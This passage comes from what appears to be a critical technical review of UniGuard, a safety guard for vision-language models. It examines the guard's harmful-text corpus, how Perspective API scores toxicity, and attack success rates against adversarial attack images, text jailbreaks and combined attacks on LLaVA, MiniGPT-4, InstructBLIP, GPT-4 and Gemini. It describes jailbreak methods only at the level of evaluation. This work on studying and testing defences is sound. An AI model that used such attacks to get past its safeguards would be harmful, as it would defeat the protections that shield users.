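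Strong steering raised the 10% model's prediction error on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, compared with a rise from 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean model. Above 10% toxic data, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's. These are small models and 4chan is an extreme source, so the best percentage will probably differ elsewhere, as Li and colleagues expect.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, had earlier found that filtering toxic text out of the training data makes a model less likely to produce toxicity but worse at identifying it. A filter that kept 90.8% of one large collection lowered the model's summary score for toxic output by 18.1 and its score for identifying toxicity by only 1.0.

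For UniGuard, these results suggest that the frozen model's training may matter at least as much as the choice of strings. Li and colleagues changed the weights by training on toxic text, whereas Oh and colleagues leave them fixed, so the guard can only use whatever representation of toxicity the model already has. The same 574 strings could therefore work well on one model and badly on another.

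Oh and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether the content of the strings matters. If it does, the guard should beat a method without a corpus, such as blurring the image, by the most on the subjects the strings cover best. On LLaVA, the guard with optimised text left 0.9% of answers threatening, against 3.2% with blurring, a reduction of nearly three quarters. For profanity, the figures were 22.3% and 30.6%, a reduction of about a quarter. This matches the expectation, since threats are common among the printed strings. On MiniGPT-4, however, the guard had only 15% fewer threatening answers than blurring and 42% fewer profane ones. Threats were rare on both models with either defence, so the LLaVA pattern may well be chance.

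### Harmful answers unlike the strings

A polite, well-organised answer can explain how to do something dangerous without containing any insult or threat, and most of its sentences could come from a textbook. Training a model to make short threats less likely would probably do little to lower the likelihood of such an answer, unless the model represents both as the same kind of harm.

Golchin and Wetter's results give reason to doubt that it would. They found that AdvBench's requests rely heavily on words with obviously bad connotations, which real attackers would tend to avoid. Across ten models, the requests drew a harmful answer 3.9% of the time on average. Removing the overt wording while keeping the intent raised the figure to 87.5%. These models had received far more safety training than 574 strings, yet their refusals still depended largely on a request's wording. The experiment concerns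 requests rather than answers, so it is only indirect evidence about UniGuard. *DetoxLLM* (2024) reports a similar weakness on the output side. Its models, which were trained to rewrite toxic text, could still produce toxic text when the toxicity was implicit.

The problem is worse when the harm depends on an image. Directions to a lift are harmless in most buildings but dangerous in a burning one. UniGuard's loss treats a string as harmful in itself, so including these directions in a list of harmful sentences would also suppress them where they are safe. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) presents a benchmark of such everyday risks, developed starting from 100,000 real user queries. Six annotators checked that a reader could not reasonably infer the risk from the text alone, and that the text and image together led to a clear warning. A harmful answer in that benchmark would often be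 an ordinary helpful one that omits the warning.

Harmful answers in another language can test whether the guard suppresses meaning or particular words. A threat in Portuguese can mean the same as an English string in AdvBench while sharing hardly any tokens with it. Both should become less likely if the guard suppresses the meaning, but if it mostly makes certain English words improbable, the Portuguese version will be unaffected or may even gain some of the probability that the English one loses. The printed strings are in English, as are the prompts in Oh and colleagues' tests, so their results are compatible with either explanation.

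Some harmless answers also closely resemble the corpus. If a user photographs a threatening letter and asks the model to transcribe it for the police, the correct answer repeats the threat word for word. A news summary that quotes a threat is a milder case. UniGuard's training includes no requests that call for quoting, so nothing in it distinguishes a quoted threat from one the model makes itself. The effect may be slight, since the model is already very likely to reproduce the words of a legible letter, and bounded noise might not change that. But if the guard softens the wording, as it did in the Instagram example, the transcription will be wrong.

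Work on cleaning text has run into the same difficulty. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method that rewrites toxic passages in a corpus before training. The method greatly reduced the toxicity of the resulting models, but it could also weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and the original tone, which can be important to a novelist or a reporter.

Guard classifiers make a related mistake. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired harmless images, sound and video with harmless text that used wording common in jailbreaks, and kept the combinations harmless too. They found that existing guards were over-sensitive to the wording. Classifiers can at least learn the difference from labelled safe examples, which UniGuard's corpus lacks.

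### Toxic text as one side of a comparison

Other researchers have used toxic text to reduce toxicity, usually by comparing it with something else. Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, worked with GPT-2, by now a very old model, in its version with 124 million parameters. They took a third of a large web corpus, scored each document for toxicity with an automatic tool, and trained a copy of GPT-2 further on the most toxic 5%, which came to 981 megabytes. When the original model writes, their method compares the two models' probabilities for each possible next token $w$:

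$$\Delta p(w) = p_{\text{original}}(w) - p_{\text{toxic}}(w)$$

If $\Delta p$ is negative, the token is more likely in the toxic copy than in the original, and the method multiplies its original probability by $e^{100\,\Delta p}$. For example, a token with probability 0.05 in the original and 0.07 in the toxic copy drops to about 0.007, while a token that is equally likely in both is unchanged. The method then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

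UniGuard's loss includes no such comparison. Most tokens in a threat are ordinary words like "your" or "the", and these count towards the sentence's likelihood just as the violent words do. The optimiser can therefore lower the loss by making ordinary words less likely, which may be one reason such a guard could make answers less fluent.

Park and Rudzicz tested their method on 1,225 prompts that had drawn toxic text from every model in an earlier study. The toxic copy cut the share of toxic continuations from 38.9% to 29.5%. Further training on the least toxic 5% of documents, without the toxic copy, cut it to 11.2%, and using both cut it to 6.09%. The toxic text helped, but examples of acceptable text helped much more, and UniGuard uses only toxic text.

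Their experiments also varied the corpus. With the original GPT-2, the most toxic 5% of documents worked better than the smaller but more extreme 2%, which left 32.0% of continuations toxic. Combined with the non-toxic training, the 2% set did slightly better, leaving 5.75% of continuations toxic against 6.09% for the 5% set. So neither size nor severity was clearly more important. Both sets were thousands of times larger than UniGuard's corpus, which would fill roughly 40 kilobytes.

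*Leashing the Inner Demons*, from the same year, does not need a collected corpus. Its method prompts a language model to write toxic text, trains a copy of the model on that text, and uses the copy's probabilities to make toxic tokens less likely. This suggests that machine-written toxic text, which is mostly what AdvBench contains, can be good enough for this purpose. Such text can also be poor, and *DetoxLLM*, whose training corpus came partly from ChatGPT, recommends that people inspect it.

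More recent work pairs each harmful response with the prompt that led to it and a correction to replace it, both of which AdvBench's strings lack. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) trains models on these three parts, assembled from datasets that have both safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt.

### How to test the choice of corpus

Oh and colleagues report no test that varies the size, source or subject of the corpus. Such a test would train a new guard for each version of the corpus and change nothing else:

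- random subsets of 10, 50 and 200 strings, to see how much the size matters;
- the full set with one subject removed, such as threats, followed by a test on that subject;
- real harmful answers from models, with and without the requests that led to them;
- harmless sentences of the same length and number.

The version with harmless sentences is probably the most informative. Noise added to an attack image can weaken the attack just by disturbing its pattern, as blurring does. If a guard trained to suppress harmless sentences, such as weather reports, protected a model as well as UniGuard does, the toxic corpus would be contributing nothing. Oh and colleagues include a random perturbation among their baselines on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, but harmless sentences would be a closer control because random noise isn't optimised in the same way.

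Judging only the answers would miss part of the effect. A tester could also measure how the guard changes the likelihood of texts that were not in the corpus. For a text $c$ of $n$ tokens, the change per token is

$$\delta(c) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\log p(c \mid x_{\text{guarded}}) - \log p(c \mid x)\right]$$

The average $\delta$ over new harmful texts, minus the average over harmless texts of similar length and style, measures how selective the guard is. If harmful texts drop by 0.50 per token and harmless ones by 0.45, the guard has mostly made the model worse at writing. If harmless texts drop by only 0.02, the suppression is specific to harm. A tester could calculate this difference separately for paraphrases of the strings, polite instructions, translations and quoted threats. The tester would have to keep near-copies together in either the training set or the test set, because a guard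 could otherwise appear to generalise by suppressing a sentence almost identical to one it was trained on.

Developers in late 2026 have richer material than AdvBench for such a test, although most of it was built for other purposes. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), published in August, looks the most suitable. It has ordered safety labels for images, user requests and responses, organised in 15 categories of harm and 55 subcategories. The response labels would let a developer select harmful answers directly, by subject and severity.

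*ContraSafe-VL* (October 2026) contains 53,101 queries that combine images and text. Nine models answered each query, and their answers were scored for harmlessness and helpfulness. The answer with the best combined score became the preferred one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the other eight. A rejected answer may therefore be safe and only slightly less helpful than the preferred one. Using all the rejected answers as a toxic corpus would suppress a good deal of ordinary text.

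Wang and colleagues' benchmark is larger still, with 183,977 samples, about a fifth of them harmless. But it labels queries rather than answers, so it would be more useful for prompting a guarded model than for training the guard. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) notes that many existing datasets give each sample a single safety label, without separate labels for the image and the text. A single label doesn't show whether the harm was in the words, in the picture or only in the combination. A corpus of harmful text should draw mainly on cases where the words themselves are harmful.

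### Misuse and bias

Oh and colleagues warn that a harmful corpus could be misused or leak toxic information. The added risk seems small for AdvBench, because Zou and colleagues published its strings in 2023, the printed ones contain nothing technical, and a deployed guard does not include them. A corpus that also covered polite but dangerous answers would be riskier, because realistic examples could contain working instructions. Ending each example before the dangerous details would reduce that risk, but a guard trained only on openings might not affect the rest of a response.

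Their second concern is that a biased guard may hurt marginalised communities more by treating their language or subjects as harmful more often. UniGuard doesn't flag anything, so it would cause harm differently from a classifier that raises false alarms. Some AdvBench strings are discriminatory, and such strings tend to name the group they attack. An optimiser can make such a string unlikely by making the group's name unlikely. The guarded model might then avoid mentioning the group, or describe it less well, even when answering a harmless question. Oh and colleagues did not measure this.

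How a corpus is assembled affects where bias can enter. Park and Rudzicz selected their toxic documents with an automatic scorer, so any group whose writing it scored too harshly would have been over-represented in the toxic set. They cite tests by the scorer's makers in which it separated toxic from non-toxic English sentences about equally well whichever group the sentence named. But changing the group named in a sentence doesn't test dialect, so a scorer could pass and still rate one community's everyday speech as more toxic. The biases in UniGuard's strings come from the people who wrote the first hundred and the model that generated the rest, since UniGuard didn't use a scorer to choose them.

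Park and Rudzicz also tested their strongest combination on texts about different groups. Toxic continuations fell from 5.83% to zero in texts about African Americans and from 1.94% to zero in those about Asian Americans. They fell from 5.83% to 2.91% for European Americans and from 2.91% to 1.94% for Hispanic and Latino Americans. These percentages are all multiples of about 0.97, which implies only about 103 texts per group, so the remaining differences between groups amount to two or three texts. The test also concerns what a model writes about a group, whereas Oh and colleagues worry mainly about how a guard treats the way a group speaks.

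To check a guard for bias, a developer could calculate $\delta$ for harmless sentences in several dialects, and for matched sentences that differ only in the group they name. If the guard lowers the likelihood of one dialect much more than another, it is biased against that dialect, even if every answer passes a toxicity test.

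## How much harm the guard prevents in its authors' tests

Oh and colleagues trained UniGuard on the open model LLaVA 1.5. When they attacked that model, it gave a harmful answer 81.6% of the time without a defence and about 25% of the time with the guard. They then applied the guard's noise and text to other models, where the results varied much more. Most of these figures come from an automatic scorer that detects abusive wording, so they cover a narrower range of harm than the phrase "attack success" suggests.

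### The attack images and the prompts

Each test input combined an attack image with text. Oh and colleagues made the images with a method by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, which adjusts an image to make a model more likely to write harmful text. Oh's team trained the guard on one such image and tested it on others. The stronger version of the attack can set pixels to any value, while the weaker version starts from an ordinary photograph and can change each pixel by at most 64/255, about a quarter of the full range. Oh and colleagues assume that attackers can't see the guard.

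The text came from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and cut each one in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long on average, is the prompt that the model has to continue. These prompts are ordinary web text that nobody wrote to get past a model's safety training, although Oh and colleagues describe them as "subtly crafted". The test pairs a deliberately hostile image with text that is often ugly but isn't an attack, so it gives little evidence about prompts written as jailbreaks.

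Oh and colleagues don't state how many prompts they used, but many of their percentages match whole numbers of answers out of 1,199. For example, 25.69% is 308 out of 1,199. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) describes a set of about 1,199 especially challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that earlier work had also used, so UniGuard was probably tested on the same set. With that many independent answers, the measured results of two defences with the same true success rate, near 25%, could easily differ by up to 3.5 percentage points by chance.

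The count also seems to be based on one answer per prompt. Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each prompt and recorded how toxic the worst one was, which is closer to what an attacker who can keep trying would get. If every attempt independently had a 25% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one harmful answer 76% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because some prompts lead to toxic text nearly every time and others hardly ever do, but it would still exceed 25%.

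### What the scorer measures

Oh and colleagues scored the answers with Perspective API, a free service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw that rates text from 0 to 1 on various attributes. They used the scores for toxicity, identity attack, threat, profanity and sexually explicit content, and counted an attack as successful if any of the five exceeded 0.5.

Perspective defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw trained the model on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites to help moderate such comments. A calm, accurate explanation of how to do something dangerous would probably score low on all five attributes, while a friendly joke with a swearword could score high. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service,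 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. They criticise presenting its toxicity score as a measure of a model's safety without acknowledging that the two don't match.

Most of the answers that still count as harmful with UniGuard are profane. With the optimised text guard, 25.17% of LLaVA's answers counted as harmful and 22.34% were above the threshold for profanity, so fewer than 3% counted as harmful only for other reasons. The first version of the paper gives 19.68% for profanity, and the later version assigns that figure to the guard with the written sentence, but profanity accounts for most of the harmful answers with either figure. A profane answer with no target counts as one success, the same as a threat against a named group.

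The measure can also count an answer as less harmful when only its wording has become milder. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective misses implicit hate speech, which depends more on background knowledge than on particular words. UniGuard's published examples mostly show softer wording, which lowers a Perspective score whether or not the underlying claim has changed. Because the measure uses a threshold, lowering an answer's score from 0.55 to 0.45 counts the same as lowering it from 0.95 to 0.05.

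Perspective may have scored only the start of longer answers. Hartmann and colleagues report that it scores only the first 501 characters of its input, an undocumented limit. That is roughly 100 to 125 tokens in English, and Oh and colleagues set answer lengths between 128 and 1,024 tokens. Unless they split the longer answers before scoring them, anything toxic after the opening went uncounted. This matters more for UniGuard than for most defences, since its loss may act mainly on the opening words of harmful text. If the guard made a model begin politely and turn abusive in its third paragraph, the answer would count as a success.

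Within its scope, the scorer is reasonably accurate. Gehman and colleagues themselves judged 100 GPT-2 continuations and agreed with Perspective on 80% of them. Errors of that size can't explain a fall from 82% to 25%. They could explain a gap of a few points between two defences, because one defence may produce a style of answer that Perspective tends to misjudge.

Perspective probably helped to choose the prompts as well as grade the answers. Gehman and colleagues chose their 1,225 most difficult prompts because each led all five of their original models to write something Perspective scored at 0.9 or higher. If UniGuard's prompts were selected similarly, LLaVA's 81.6% was measured on inputs chosen to produce this kind of text, and is weak evidence of how often the model is abusive in ordinary use. UniGuard avoids a worse circularity that Hartmann and colleagues find in other work, where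 researchers train a method on Perspective's labels and then grade it with Perspective.

### A scorer that changes and is about to close

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change, so scores from different dates aren't comparable. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. About 22,000 prompts had counted as toxic under the original 2020 scores, but fewer than 12,000 did under the new ones. Scores for threats and severe toxicity, both of which UniGuard's measure uses, changed the most. They also rescored the answers of 37 language models on a public leaderboard, and 24 models changed rank even though their answers hadn't changed.

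UniGuard's percentages are therefore comparable only with others that Oh and colleagues obtained at about the same time. Its 25% shouldn't be compared with a Perspective result from another paper.

Soon nobody will be able to repeat the measurement, because Jigsaw is shutting down Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the last day of service is December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. It stopped accepting usage requests in February 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 public datasets. These will help researchers compare a new scorer with Perspective, but they can't be used to score new model answers.

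Anyone who tests UniGuard in 2027 will therefore have to choose a different scorer and use it to rescore the undefended model and every rival defence. None of the existing replacements fully satisfies Hartmann and colleagues. Detoxify, the most popular open one, was trained on Jigsaw's own data and uses the same narrow definition of harm. Open guard classifiers such as Llama Guard let the tester define harm in a prompt, which could cover dangerous help as well as abuse, but the results then depend on the wording.

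### UniGuard against other defences

Oh and colleagues compared UniGuard with three methods that clean the image, one that alters the text, and VLGuard, which retrains the model. The text method, SmoothLLM, makes several randomly altered copies of the prompt and combines the model's responses to them. These are the attack success rates on LLaVA 1.5:

| Defence | What it changes | Stronger attack | Weaker attack |
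|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 81.61% | 73.73% |
| SmoothLLM | text | 77.86% | 71.42% |
| DiffPure | image | 40.42% | 30.27% |
| 3×3 blur | image | 39.03% | 31.53% |
| Compression | image | 37.70% | 34.11% |
| VLGuard | model weights | 33.42% | 28.77% |
| UniGuard, written sentence | image and text | 25.69% | 21.52% |
| UniGuard, optimised text | image and text | 25.17% | 19.95% |

The guard removes more than two thirds of the harmful answers under either attack. Every defense that disturbs the image, even a crude one, removes about half or more, while SmoothLLM, which leaves the image alone, removes very few. So the attack image caused much of LLaVA's toxic output. The guard was trained on one attack image, but it also protects against others made by the same method, including ones with much smaller changes. This supports part of the fourth premise, that an addition trained on one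 attack image works on others, although both kinds of test image come from the same family of attacks.

The paper's text reports a 12% improvement over the best baseline. This is the percentage-point difference between UniGuard (25.17%) and compression (37.70%), and it dates from the paper's first version, which didn't include VLGuard. Against VLGuard, UniGuard's lead is about 8 points under the stronger attack and 9 under the weaker one.

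Sampling error is too small to explain a gap of 8 points, but there are two other reasons to treat it with some caution. The later version of the paper added VLGuard's figures without changing the other defences' attack success rates, so Oh and colleagues probably scored VLGuard's answers some time after the rest, possibly with a different version of Perspective. Perspective may also score VLGuard's answers inaccurately. VLGuard's training data, described in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024), teaches a model to explain why a harmful image is harmful. A refusal that names the racism or sexual content involved could score above 0.5, and Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective tends to label speech against hatred as hateful. VLGuard's worst result relative to the other defences is on sexually explicit content, where 15.9% of its answers were over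 the threshold, compared with 14.1% for a blur and 8.0% for UniGuard with optimised text. It is unclear how many of VLGuard's answers over the threshold were really explicit.

The table has smaller problems as well. SmoothLLM's toxicity is an average over several responses, so it is measured slightly differently from that of the other methods. Compression has the same toxicity, 31.94%, and the same perplexity, 5.65, under both attacks, although its attack success rates differ. This looks like a copying mistake. When Oh and colleagues used a 16-token optimised text guard alone, the perplexity of the answers, which measures how strange they are, is given as 877.6 in the first version of the paper and 87.6 in the second. These problems don't change the overall picture, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

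LLaVA 1.5 also had a lot of room for improvement. Its developers built it by training Vicuna, a text model, to handle images, and Zong and colleagues found that this weakened Vicuna's existing safety behaviour. On a set of 200 unsafe questions, the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5%, while the LLaVA built from it failed to refuse 26.5%. Harmful material in the image training data was part of the cause, but removing the samples they had identified and retraining the model only lowered the figure to 22.5%. A guard has more harmful responses to prevent on such a model than on one whose developers gave it safety training with images.

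### Which part of the guard does the work

Oh and colleagues tested the image guard and the text guard separately on LLaVA under the stronger attack. With a noise bound of 32/255, the image guard left attack success at 53.67%. Doubling the bound to 64/255 lowered it to 38.78%. The next table combines these results with the figure for a blur, on the assumption that the complete guard also uses noise of up to 64/255.

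| Image treatment | No text guard | Written sentence | Optimised text, 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.61% | 67.36% | 56.21% |
| 3×3 blur | 39.03% | not reported | not reported |
| Image guard, 64/255 | 38.78% | 25.69% | 25.17% |

The image guard did better than a 3×3 blur by a quarter of a percentage point, or about three answers out of 1,199. The guard took 5,000 rounds of optimisation against 574 harmful sentences, while the blur needs no training, corpus or access to the model.

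The image guard and the blur gave similar results on most attributes. Profanity was 30.1% with the image guard and 30.6% with the blur, toxicity was 31.9% and 32.3%, and threats were 3.17% with both. If the image guard worked by making text like its corpus less likely, it should do best on threats, because most of the strings that AdvBench's creators printed are threats or calls to do harm. The only clear difference was in sexually explicit content, at 9.1% with the image guard and 14.1% with the blur. The learned noise may therefore do something that a blur doesn't, but most of its effect on LLaVA is what one would expect from any treatment that disrupts the attacker's pattern. Untrained noise of the same size would be a useful comparison, but Oh and colleagues' main table for LLaVA doesn't include it.

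Training the text guard makes a difference only when it is used alone, where the optimised tokens beat the written sentence by 11 points. With the image guard added, the gap is half a point, well within sampling error. The optimiser probably causes more variation than that. A 32-token text guard did worse than a 16-token one, at 60.24% against 56.21%, even though the optimiser had more tokens to adjust. Another training run could easily have reversed the order of the two complete guards.

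The written sentence seems to work better when the image guard is applied first. On its own, it removes 17% of the harmful answers, lowering the rate from 81.61% to 67.36%. Added to the image guard, it removes 34% of those that remain, lowering the rate from 38.78% to 25.69%. The optimised text removes about a third with or without the image guard. A plausible reason is that the attack image stops the model from following instructions to behave well, so an instruction becomes useful only after something has weakened the image. If so, any treatment that weakens the attack equally well should let the sentence work, even if it doesn't use learned noise.

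This makes the empty cells in the table the most important ones. If the written sentence removed 34% of the harmful answers that survive a blur, combining the two would leave about 26%, the same as UniGuard. If the sentence removed only 17%, as it does with an untreated image, the combination would leave about 32%, and the learned noise would account for the difference of 6 or 7 points. Testing this requires no training, only another run over the same prompts. Oh and colleagues' results show that treating both the image and the text protects LLaVA much better than treating either one, but without that run they don't show that either treatment has to be learned.

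### Other open models

The fourth premise also requires the guard to work on models other than the one used in training. Oh and colleagues applied the noise and text they had learned on LLaVA to two other open models from 2023. MiniGPT-4 joins an image encoder to Vicuna, while InstructBLIP uses an intermediate component to select the image features that are relevant to the user's instruction. VLGuard is missing from these results, so the comparison is with the simpler methods. Again, the figures are attack success rates:

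| Defence | MiniGPT-4, stronger attack | MiniGPT-4, weaker attack | InstructBLIP, stronger attack | InstructBLIP, weaker attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.20% | 41.77% | 59.80% | 58.47% |
| 3×3 blur | 38.92% | 36.35% | 69.31% | 55.55% |
| Compression | 35.21% | 34.35% | 69.22% | 57.80% |
| DiffPure | 41.32% | 42.56% | 68.31% | 56.13% |
| SmoothLLM | 28.78% | 29.67% | 59.26% | 49.72% |
| UniGuard, optimised text | 24.98% | 25.94% | 59.35% | 52.34% |
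| UniGuard, written sentence | 25.88% | 21.02% | 43.79% | 41.03% |

On MiniGPT-4, both versions of the guard cut harmful answers by about a third under the stronger attack. The better version had a harmful-answer rate of 24.98%, compared with 28.78% for SmoothLLM, the best baseline. The paper reports this gap of 3.8 percentage points as a 13.2% improvement, which is a relative figure, whereas the percentage it reports for LLaVA is a difference of 12 percentage points. The version with the written sentence beat SmoothLLM by 2.9 points, which could be chance.

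On InstructBLIP, the guard with optimised text barely lowered the attack success rate under the stronger attack, from 59.80% to 59.35%. SmoothLLM did slightly better under that attack and somewhat better under the weaker one. Oh and colleagues say that UniGuard has the lowest attack success rate on every model, but this is true only if one counts whichever version of the guard did better.

The version with the written sentence brought InstructBLIP down to 43.79%. The two versions share the same image noise and differ only in their text. Under the stronger attack, the noise and tokens that Oh and colleagues had learned on LLaVA together improved InstructBLIP by less than half a point, and replacing the tokens with an English sentence improved it by another 15.6 points. Probably neither the noise nor the tokens transferred well, though the noise may have helped and the tokens cancelled out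 the benefit. The optimiser picked the tokens for their effect on LLaVA, so there is no particular reason they should work on a different model, whereas any model that follows instructions in English can use the written sentence. Across the four columns, the written sentence beat the optimised text three times and lost once, by 0.9 points.

The results of the cleaning methods are another reason to be careful about what transferred. Blurring the image halved attack success on LLaVA but slightly raised it on MiniGPT-4 under the stronger attack. On InstructBLIP, all three cleaning methods raised attack success by 8 to 10 points. The "stronger" attack also succeeded less often than the "weaker" one on MiniGPT-4. If the attack images had been causing much of the toxic output on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, disrupting the images' patterns should have reduced it. Most of the toxicity probably came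 from the prompts, which invite a toxic continuation with or without an image.

This would also explain why SmoothLLM, nearly useless on LLaVA, was the best of the other defences here. So the results on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP mainly show whether UniGuard makes a model's continuations of ugly sentences less toxic. On MiniGPT-4 it does, but the written sentence might have achieved most of that improvement without any noise, and the ablation covers only LLaVA. The results on these two models provide little evidence that noise learned on one model defends another against attack images that work on it.

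### GPT-4 and Gemini Pro

Oh and colleagues also tried UniGuard on two proprietary models, whose weights they couldn't see. OpenAI's model is GPT-4V in the first version of the paper and GPT-4o in the later version. According to the first version, OpenAI's own content filter blocked about 30% of the attack prompts before the model answered, and about 10% of the remaining prompts succeeded. So only around 7% of all prompts succeeded, which leaves little for a guard to prevent. They report that UniGuard still lowered the success rate.

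The researchers switched off the adjustable safety filter on Google's Gemini Pro. The attacks then worked, and the guard with the written sentence gave what they call a remarkable improvement. This may be somewhat encouraging for a developer who runs Gemini Pro without its filter. But the test can't show how much UniGuard adds when the filter is on, which is more useful for everyone else to know.

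The first version of the paper says limited resources prevented tests of other defences on the proprietary models. These tests therefore can't show whether the learned noise helped or whether the sentence alone would have done as well. The sentence is the more likely cause of the improvement, given the results on InstructBLIP and how heavily both companies train their models to follow instructions.

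### Direct requests for harmful help

Oh and colleagues measured something other than toxic wording in only one test, which they report in an appendix. It uses the test set that Zong and colleagues built for VLGuard, which contains 558 safe images, each paired with a harmful instruction about what the image shows, and 442 images that are harmful in themselves, such as hateful memes. None of the images has an attack pattern added, so the test covers users who simply ask for something the model should refuse.

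Without a defence, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA failed to refuse 87.4% of the harmful instructions and 61.8% of the harmful images. UniGuard cut these rates to 1.4% and 1.0%, and VLGuard cut them to 2.0% and 1.0%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, UniGuard cut the failure rate on harmful images from 73.1% to 1.3%, and VLGuard cut it to 1.8%. Where the two defences differ, the gap is only two or three answers, so they are effectively tied. That is impressive for UniGuard, because VLGuard's training used about 3,000 examples of the same kind as the test.

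The 1.4% attack success rate is also surprising, because UniGuard's loss never rewards refusing. The test counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of standard refusal phrases, so nearly every guarded answer included one. Garbled answers can't explain the result, because a garbled answer without a refusal phrase would count as a success for the attacker.

The text guard is one possible explanation, since a written sentence telling the model to leave out harmful content could have made it refuse. The appendix table labels the defence only "UniGuard", so it is unclear whether Oh and colleagues used the version with that sentence. Mo and colleagues found that a handwritten safety reminder did not help Vicuna, the model inside LLaVA 1.5, resist jailbreaks, but direct requests are easier to refuse. Testing the sentence alone would show whether it has this effect.

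Phrase matching can catch polite but dangerous instructions that Perspective would mostly miss, because they contain no refusal. But it counts an answer as safe if the model apologises and then gives the instructions anyway, and it counts a harmless answer as harmful if the model changes the subject without refusing. Zong and colleagues knew it could err in both directions, and they also checked their results on text requests with Llama Guard.

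The phrase count also gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. The same test set therefore pairs each of the 558 safe images with a harmless instruction as well, and Zong and colleagues used GPT-4V to judge how helpful the answers were. UniGuard's appendix reports results only for the two harmful parts.

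## Harm the guard misses and harmless requests it disturbs

UniGuard adds the same noise and text to every request, so a developer can't make it stricter only for attacks. Larger noise or a more forceful instruction should prevent more harmful answers, but either will probably spoil more ordinary ones too. A separate team has measured both kinds of error for one part of the guard, the handwritten sentence.

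### The written sentence on its own

In *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, Yeon, Ha and colleagues (ICML 2026) compared their new defence, FlowGuard, with several others. They tested UniGuard by appending only its handwritten sentence to every request and left the images unchanged, so the results don't measure how well its learned noise or optimised tokens work. They label this version "UniGuard" in their results tables, and a reader who skips the appendix could mistake it for the whole method.

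They took harmful requests from three benchmarks and sent them to the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, both directly and under nine jailbreak attacks, repeating everything five times. They judged whether an answer was harmful by the benchmarks' own labels and policy categories, with automatic rules where necessary. They checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 96. This definition of harm covers dangerous help as well as abuse, so it is broader than the Perspective scores in Oh and colleagues' main tests.

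These are the attack success rates on one of the three benchmarks, MM-SafetyBench, with the classifier Llama Guard 4 for comparison:

| Type of input | No defence | Written sentence | Share of harmful answers the sentence removed | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 38.2% | 14.8% | 61% | 6.2% |
| Three text attacks | 52.0–58.4% | 39.5–44.8% | 23–24% | 5.8–8.5% |
| Three image attacks | 51.0–84.0% | 44.3–68.1% | 13–19% | 4.1–11.5% |
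| Three combined attacks | 87.0–96.0% | 70.8–82.4% | 14–19% | 8.8–20.2% |

The sentence helps a lot when a user simply asks for something harmful, but much less when the user attacks the model. It lowered the success rate of one pixel-based image attack from 51.0% to 44.3%, and of the strongest combined attack from 96.0% to 82.4%.

Oh's team also used that pixel-based attack, which was developed by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. In Oh's tests, the sentence alone removed 17% of LLaVA's harmful answers under the stronger version of the attack, compared with 13% here. The two teams used different prompts, attack strengths and ways of judging harm, so the similar results are decent evidence that the sentence has a small effect against such images.

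The text attacks also made the sentence less effective, so the effect isn't specific to attack images. Probably the sentence mainly strengthens whatever safety behaviour the model already has, and a jailbreak succeeds by getting past that behaviour.

LLaVA with UniGuard failed to refuse only 1.4% of harmful instructions in Oh and colleagues' appendix, which is an odd result. The written sentence removed just 61% of the harmful answers to direct requests in Yeon and colleagues' test, which suggests that it didn't cause the 1.4% rate alone. But the two tests used different requests, model sizes and scoring, so the sentence could still explain a large part of the result.

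The complete guard would probably do much better than the sentence alone against pixel-based attacks, because noise greatly weakened them in Oh's tests. There is less reason to expect an improvement against text attacks, which put no pattern in the image for the noise to disrupt. Noise may also do little against image attacks that rely on words the model can read in the picture, because noise that leaves a photograph recognisable probably leaves large lettering readable too.

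Results on newer models were similar. Adding the sentence lowered the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-VL from 39.5% to 15.2% for direct requests and from 52.1% to 45.1% for Qi's attack. All four figures are within 1.3 points of LLaVA's. On Gemma 3, a small Google model, the strongest combined attack still succeeded 76.2% of the time with the sentence in place.

Yeon and colleagues were comparing their own method with rivals, so some of the baselines should be treated with caution. This matters less for this baseline, because it just appends a sentence, which is hard to implement badly.

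### Harm that needs both the image and the text

Some harm arises only when a model combines its inputs. Yeon and colleagues give the example of a user who sends a photograph of household chemicals and asks "What can I cook with this?" The photograph and the question are each harmless, but an ordinary helpful answer could poison someone.

Zhang and colleagues presented CrossGuard, a guard classifier for requests whose text and image are each safe but together convey harmful intent, at the language-technology conference ACL in July 2026. They found that existing models and guards that worked well on openly harmful requests did much worse on SIUO, a set of 167 of these combined cases. They blame this partly on a lack of data, because people have to construct most such pairs by hand. They therefore generated pairs automatically in 14 categories of harm and trained CrossGuard on them, together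 with openly harmful requests and ordinary questions about images.

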